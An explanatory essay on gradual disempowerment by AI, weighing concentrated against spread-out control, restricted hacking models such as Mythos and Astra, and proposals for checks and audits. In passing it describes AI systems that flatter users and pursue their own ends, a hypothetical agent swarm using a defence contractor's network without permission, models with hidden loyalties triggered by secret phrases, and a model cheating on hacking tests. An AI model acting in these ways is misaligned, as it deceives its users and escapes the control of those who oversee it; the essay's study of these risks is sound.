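Even with advanced AI, one country may find it hard to see what another has delegated to machines. Its AI can't be sure that the other country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting that AI's code and training data. The other country may refuse because it hasn't been able to inspect the first country's AI and fears that it will pass on secrets. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises this problem while trying to make the best case for the view it criticises.

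In the LessWrong discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant, who co-wrote the paper, imagines local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat that serves it perfectly. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to make binding threats first, or the less sophisticated diplomats might reject a power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave their side powerless. In this participant's view, the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

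### Whether human power has to concentrate first

Competition explains how a shift among humans could lead to a shift to machines, but either can happen without the other.

Suppose one government gets so far ahead that no rival can threaten it. It replaces its soldiers and clerks with AI, and its citizens lose most of their influence. But it no longer has to delegate in a hurry, so it can test each new system for years, buy from developers who have no contact with each other, and keep enough trained people to run essential services without AI. A few humans gain and keep power over all the others. In Bales's terms, people suffer domination, but humanity is not disenfranchised. This would last only if the rulers kept up these precautions and their successors could command the same systems, unlike al-Salih's son, who could not command the Mamluks.

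*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sketches a scenario meant to make total disempowerment as plausible as possible. About 20 companies lead in AI. America, China, Europe and the Middle East each develop their own AI, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for particular customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are somewhat misaligned, and anyone who uses them gets ahead. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as that AI systems are worthy successors to humanity. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that devotes more than 99% of what it produces to its own ends.

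In that world machines could gain nearly everything without any country or company pulling ahead of the others. The essay calls this story coherent but says changes this large are unlikely.

Power therefore does not have to shift among humans before it shifts to machines, and a concentration of power among humans could even protect human control by ending the race. A shift of power among humans is most likely to cause a shift to machines while several rivals still think they could win or lose.

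### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will change society so fast that people can't adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. They expect the last to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

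They also think people can keep control without reading everything a machine does. Engineers can limit what a system has access to, monitor it, and build in automatic shutoffs, like circuit breakers. More human jobs would then consist of supervising AI. Careful companies may also win in the market. In 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise then lost its permit to operate in California and its owner later closed the taxi business, while Waymo, a more cautious rival, expanded.

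Some of this fits what happened in 2026. The monitors at Anthropic and the shutdown at OpenAI are examples of the control Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But AI companies have delegated research to AI quickly. They face fewer obstacles than hospitals do, and they build the systems that everyone else will use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues weaken this prediction but don't refute it, because giving a few pence to charity hardly goes against a person's interests.

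Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt a sudden loss of control, but not to doubt gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. Cruise faced consequences for its mistake because everyone could see who had been hurt. If a tax office comes to depend on software it can't replace over 20 years, there may be no accident to investigate. Slow adoption helps only if people use the extra time to keep alternatives available.

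### Votes and resistance

People can also use the law to stop a process that harms them. In the LessWrong discussion *Gradual disempowerment*, a commenter asks what would prevent a politician from winning on a promise to stop building gold statues of AI gods while everyone starves. Probably nothing would prevent it in a country with fair elections. But gradual disempowerment is more plausible if nobody is starving when the important decisions are made. Each step toward it might make public services cheaper and better, so voters would have no reason to object until much later.

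A government that delegates decisions to machines might become unable to carry out voters' wishes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen. Officials treat human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then lose the skills they no longer practise, until they can't effectively challenge the machines' decisions. Voters could still elect a new government, but it would inherit the same software and the same shortage of people who could do the work without it.

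Voters don't have complete control today either. Even a large majority may be unable to make a company close a data centre, because courts protect the company's rights. A fair test of gradual disempowerment would therefore compare people's future influence with the influence they have now, but researchers don't yet have a good way to measure influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, even for military AI, and that people may not notice a series of small losses until they have given up their authority. This counts against the suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could leave most of the work until the problem starts to appear.

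Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a broader criticism of two scenarios: the one by Kulveit and his colleagues, and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI slowly add up to the collapse of society. He argues that both include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People in these scenarios hardly organise, protest or change their minds. He thinks people in real societies would do all three, so events could take different paths, reverse or change suddenly.

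Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they expect. If customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their work or their country's independence may start a serious conflict before AI can do either. He calls such a conflict a social singularity, by analogy with the technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI progress transforms everything.

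He is right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete, but resistance often fails, as it did for the Luddites. Workers have more power to resist while employers and rulers still need them, so they would do best to resist before AI can replace them. Jedlička's point about expectations is a reason to think some will. It is less clear that they would slow AI everywhere, because a country whose workers blocked it might fall behind one whose workers did not.

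### Many machines

If many AI systems compete, each might stop the others from taking over. Bales thinks people could then ally with some systems against the rest. Such competition is a safeguard against a single machine ruling everyone, though copies of the same model may be too alike to check each other.

A balance among strong powers does not always protect a weak one. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the 18th century, and they kept the balance among themselves partly by dividing Poland, which no longer existed as a state by 1795. In 1839, by contrast, the great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality because each preferred a neutral Belgium to one controlled by a rival, and the arrangement lasted until Germany invaded in 1914. Humans among powerful machines could end up like Poland or like Belgium. They would be much safer if they had effective control of some of the machines.

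Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want governments to design such a balance deliberately. They argue that certain advanced AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They trace how the four actors gain and use economic and physical power, formal authority, and power over what people know and the stories they believe. They propose checks and balances among the four, modelled on the separation of powers and federalism.

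Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues make this proposal because current laws treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and each comparison leaves something out. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, borrows from product-safety law and sorts AI systems mainly by use. In their view, this approach gives too little attention to who gains power earlier, when companies design and build the models.

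They call AI an actor because AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and make trades with little human involvement. They don't claim that AI is conscious or should have rights. But a bank that uses AI to refuse loans can change the rules, overrule a decision or buy a different model. The bank therefore still holds the power by the four tests of effective control, and treating the model as a separate actor could help it escape blame. The term "actor" fits better where no person or organisation could realistically change or replace a system.

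A related proposal would keep a human answerable for everything an AI agent does. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts a swarm of agents, which call on agents from other companies, and the house ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

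Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", run by AI systems but owned by identifiable humans. Such a corporation could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate, so that a court could trace the action to an owner. The AI managers would have a reason to obey the law, because fines would take money and computing power they needed for their goals.

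This would make it much clearer whom to sue, but would not put the owner in charge. Arbel and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the objections to their own plan. If these corporations outcompeted companies that people run, as Patel expects automated firms to do, machines could manage most property while humans still owned it. An owner who collected the profits but could not judge the managers' decisions would be much like the king whose name is on the tax office. He would have more power than the king only if he could still replace the managers with others who could run the business.

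## Whether spreading access keeps power in balance

One way to keep some machines under people's effective control is to give nearly everyone access to capable AI, so that no government or company can easily dominate the rest. But wide access also helps people who want to do harm, and restricting access gives more power to the few who have it.

Suppose 100 million people can use an AI system that would help them attack a country's power grid. If one in a million of them wants to, there are 100 attackers. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is

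1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose only 10,000 people can use the system. Even if nobody checks their intentions, there is only about a 1% chance that the group includes an attacker. But whoever chooses the 10,000 can leave out rivals and critics.

Better defences could make wide access much safer. If they cut each attacker's chance of success to 0.01%, the chance that at least one of 100 attackers succeeds would fall to about 1%. However, the same AI may help with many kinds of attack, and defenders would need equally strong defences against all of them.

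### Making technology spread

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for spreading technology in *Balance of Power* (2025). He fears big government, big business and big mobs (millions of people following one leader). But he also thinks all three have driven progress, so he wants them to keep each other in check.

In Buterin's account, two things used to stop the strongest from taking everything. Distance, slow communication and internal quarrels made large organisations clumsy, and technology spread as workers took their skills to new jobs and rivals copied products. Without these limits, someone with twice your resources makes more than twice your progress, so next year the ratio might be 2.02 to 1. At that growth rate of 1% a year, the ratio would take about 70 years to reach 4 to 1, which leaves plenty of time for copying, but at 50% a year it would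 take less than two years.

Buterin thinks both brakes are weakening. Automation lets a few people run a worldwide business, and companies increasingly sell products that customers can use but can't inspect or change. Ideas may therefore spread further than ever without spreading control over the technology. A Victorian manufacturer could buy a rival's loom and take it apart, whereas someone who pays for a closed AI model only gets answers from a data centre.

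Buterin's solution is to "mandate more diffusion" (quoted from a repost by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange). His examples include the European Union's rule on USB-C charging ports, Chinese rules that made foreign companies share their technology, and bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He suggests taxing products according to how closed they are, with no tax for companies that share their technology. He also favours tools that connect to a company's service without its permission, such as an independent app for reading a social network.

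Forcing companies to share their technology works better for chargers than for AI models. Someone could use a shared model to break into a hospital's network, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Rivals already match the best models within months, so a government might gain little by forcing companies to share them sooner. A government strong enough to force every company to share would also be the kind of big government that Buterin fears, unless somebody could force it to share too.

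Buterin had addressed part of the danger in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism, arguing that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and more secure software. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. When defence is easy, small groups can stay independent without a powerful protector. He did not trust a few well-meaning people to control AI instead. Fortune (2023) quotes his complaint that OpenAI's structure had put power in an "undemocratic and unaccountable board".

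Defence may win in some fields and lose in others. In the online debate *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, a commenter objects that relying on defence is a bet that it will beat every weapon small groups could ever build. One of the two debaters, cousin_it, replies that the most likely weapons copy themselves, like engineered viruses and computer worms, and that the world's "immune systems" against them are improving too. He admits that this doesn't cover every possibility. His argument is probably stronger for worms, since a repair can reach millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine takes months to make and people have to agree to take it.

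### Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including one that let an attacker crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Nobody had noticed that flaw for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the company's plan to let defenders find and repair such flaws before attackers had a similar model.

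OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

| Announced in 2026 | Model | Who would get its strongest hacking abilities |
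|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 1 September | Astra | A small group of testers, then more defenders |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 and other Claude models | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers |

The first organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing built or maintained software that much of the world runs on. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

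OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, was only weeks behind. By the end of April it was planning to give GPT-5.5-Cyber to more organisations than had access to Anthropic's Mythos (Dataconomy, 2026). In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards.

By autumn, open-weight models had partly caught up. The security company Irregular tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Another company, Vals, ran two tests on imitation corporate networks. An open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed 73% of tasks on average, while OpenAI's best hacking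 model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* adds that an attack with DeepSeek's model cost $2–3, compared with $17–46 for OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

These scores may make the open models look better than they are. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Such memory would help much less with software the model had never seen. Real companies also have staff who may notice an intruder.

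The restriction on Mythos seems to have given defenders a head start of some months, and how much that helps depends on how fast they can fix flaws. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing them. If defenders could fix 1,000 of 10,000 flaws a month, a six-month head start would leave 4,000 for attackers to find, and hospitals that install updates late would have more left unfixed.

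In October 2026, people reported a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, which some called "Black October". Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when the risks of AI hacking started to materialise, but he also thinks the strain on the people responding looks like the system working. A surge in reported flaws is ambiguous evidence, because defenders report flaws that attackers might otherwise have kept to themselves.

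### The people who choose

Restricting a model gives power to whoever decides on the exceptions. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not easily tell whom it had left out. Many defenders without special access found that the leading models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

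The US government then showed that it could overrule the company. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with key safeguards removed, to selected defenders. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for all its customers.

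Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations.

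Narrow access had therefore left the most capable hacking tool under the control of a private company, which was itself controlled by officials who did not have to explain their decisions. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also publish its criteria for access and hear appeals.

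### Sharing control without giving everyone everything

In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that nobody, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He attributes the success of the United States to checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been virtuous or brilliant. He accepts that the risks of AI are real but points out that governments have often used real threats, such as Soviet spies in the 1950s, to justify taking away people's freedom.

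Developers can restrict dangerous abilities while sharing the rest. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that limit help with hacking and some biology. On one test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the public lost very little on that kind of task. Such safeguards are imperfect, so OpenAI also has to monitor what people do with its model Astra. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for an earlier model.

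This protects against malicious users but not against the people who run the company. To guard against a company's leaders, Forethought advises armies to buy from several independent suppliers. Sharing access among branches of government and bringing in outside auditors could also help.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given company supplying AI to an army has built in a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that somebody secretly controls the whole automated force. With three suppliers that each provide a third, the chance that at least one has done this rises to 14%. But the chance that two or more have is 0.7%, and their systems would have to be loyal to the same person to give that person most of the force. A third of an army could still be enough to seize power if the rest did nothing, as most of the German army did in 1920, so the other systems would need instructions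 to defend the government. The suppliers would also have to be independent. If all three trained their models on data from the same source, one act of tampering could affect the whole army.

If only the president's staff had the best AI, they could produce emergency orders faster than anyone could study them. Judges and legislators with equally good models could look for illegal steps in each order, and an opposition party could check where the money was going. All of them would need systems that the president could not switch off, and the June directive suggests that systems rented from an ordinary company might not be safe from this. They would also need people or machines to act on what they found. South Korea's lawmakers could end martial law partly because some soldiers had delayed the troops.

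Auditors from outside the company have to check that a model has no hidden loyalty. Talking to the model isn't enough, because the loyalty might appear only after a secret phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, far too many to try. Auditors would also have to examine the training data, the records of who changed it and the model's internal workings. Companies guard these closely, and an auditor who depends on a company's goodwill may not press very hard.

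### One ruler with a loyal superintelligence

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, instead defends concentrating control of artificial superintelligence (ASI). He would prefer that nobody build ASI until people understand it much better. But if someone builds one that obeys orders, he thinks it would be safer if one person or a small group controlled it than if many people did.

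Herd favours spreading today's models widely, but not AIs that can invent new weapons or quickly build a stronger AI, because an owner could use one to turn a little power into a great deal. Stopping millions of owners from doing this would require close surveillance of factories and computers everywhere. Whoever ran the surveillance would then have the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to prevent.

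Herd then argues that secure power would make most people morally better. Past rulers feared overthrow, needed other people's labour and land, and heard mostly what their advisers thought they wanted to hear. One Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nobody to fear and could learn the truth by asking. He could also make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. Most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, so Herd expects such a ruler to become kinder over decades or centuries. Herd guesses there is a 90–99% chance that the outcome would be good or very good.

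A commenter under the essay replies that the rulers in Herd's examples did terrible things for fairly small gains. The commenter thinks being willing to do this makes someone evil, and that the willingness remains when the incentives are gone. Herd answers that people don't divide neatly into good and evil, and that his ruler would no longer profit from hurting anyone.

Another reader, commenting on the debate, doubts that comfort improves people. People often change because something in their lives has gone wrong, the reader argues, and a ruler could distract himself forever. The reader imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a difficulty he hasn't requested, and says nobody could predict what he would become. The AI's manner would also affect the ruler, since it could lead him towards Confucianism or Scientology as easily as towards Herd's preferred morality.

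The hardest problem for Herd is the period before the ruler is secure. Herd himself says that competition for power makes people worse and favours bad people, and this ruler would have just won the most important competition in history. Herd also admits that his probabilities have no precedent. If Herd is wrong, nobody could correct the mistake, whereas voters can remove a bad government at the next election. Even a kind ruler would dominate everyone else in Bales's sense, because he could always change his mind.

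Herd and cousin_it agree that avoiding both extremes would be best. They disagree about which is worse, and cousin_it thinks an all-powerful ruler is a much more certain danger than a weapon someone might build in a basement.

### Whether balance slows the shift to machines

Dividing power among humans can slow the shift of power to machines if the people who share it can block each other, but can speed up the shift if they can only race each other.

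Suppose a government has three branches, and each has a 70% chance of wanting to let AI make a certain kind of decision. If all three have to agree, the chance that AI gets the job is

0.7³ ≈ 34%

Now suppose that three rival companies face the same choice, and that if any of them delegates, the others have to follow or go out of business. The chance that they all end up delegating is

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

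A single ruler would have a 70% chance of delegating power to machines. Splitting power three ways halves that chance in a government with vetoes, but makes delegation almost certain in a race.

Courts and parliaments can act slowly because neither can eliminate the other. Rival states and companies often have to move faster, and the more rivals there are, the harder it is for all of them to hold back. If each has a 95% chance of holding back in a given year, the chance that all of them do is 90% with two rivals but only 36% with twenty. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an earlier essay by Herd, suggests that humanity could survive a balance among a handful of superintelligences controlled by different governments, but not indefinitely.

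Diffusion could also weaken the race by reducing the advantage of being first. In the earlier example of two rivals dividing 100, a side that delegated alone got 80, minus 15 for the loss of control. Suppose the other side can quickly copy whatever the AI discovers, so that delegating alone brings only 60. The side that delegates then gets 45, less than the 50 it would get if both held back. If its rival delegates, a side gets 40 by keeping people in charge and 35 by delegating too, so neither side has a reason to delegate.

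This works only when what spreads is discoveries, such as a new drug or a better chip design. Spreading the AI itself gives every rival the means to delegate to it, and the hundredth company to get it may be more reckless than the first three. Buterin's proposals would spread some discoveries and some AI, so they could either ease or intensify the race.

Barak expects that it will be hard to resist handing control to AI for economic or military advantage, but he thinks people and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency. A legislature can make that choice for every company under its laws at once, so that none of them loses by going slowly, but no legislature can make it for both the United States and China.
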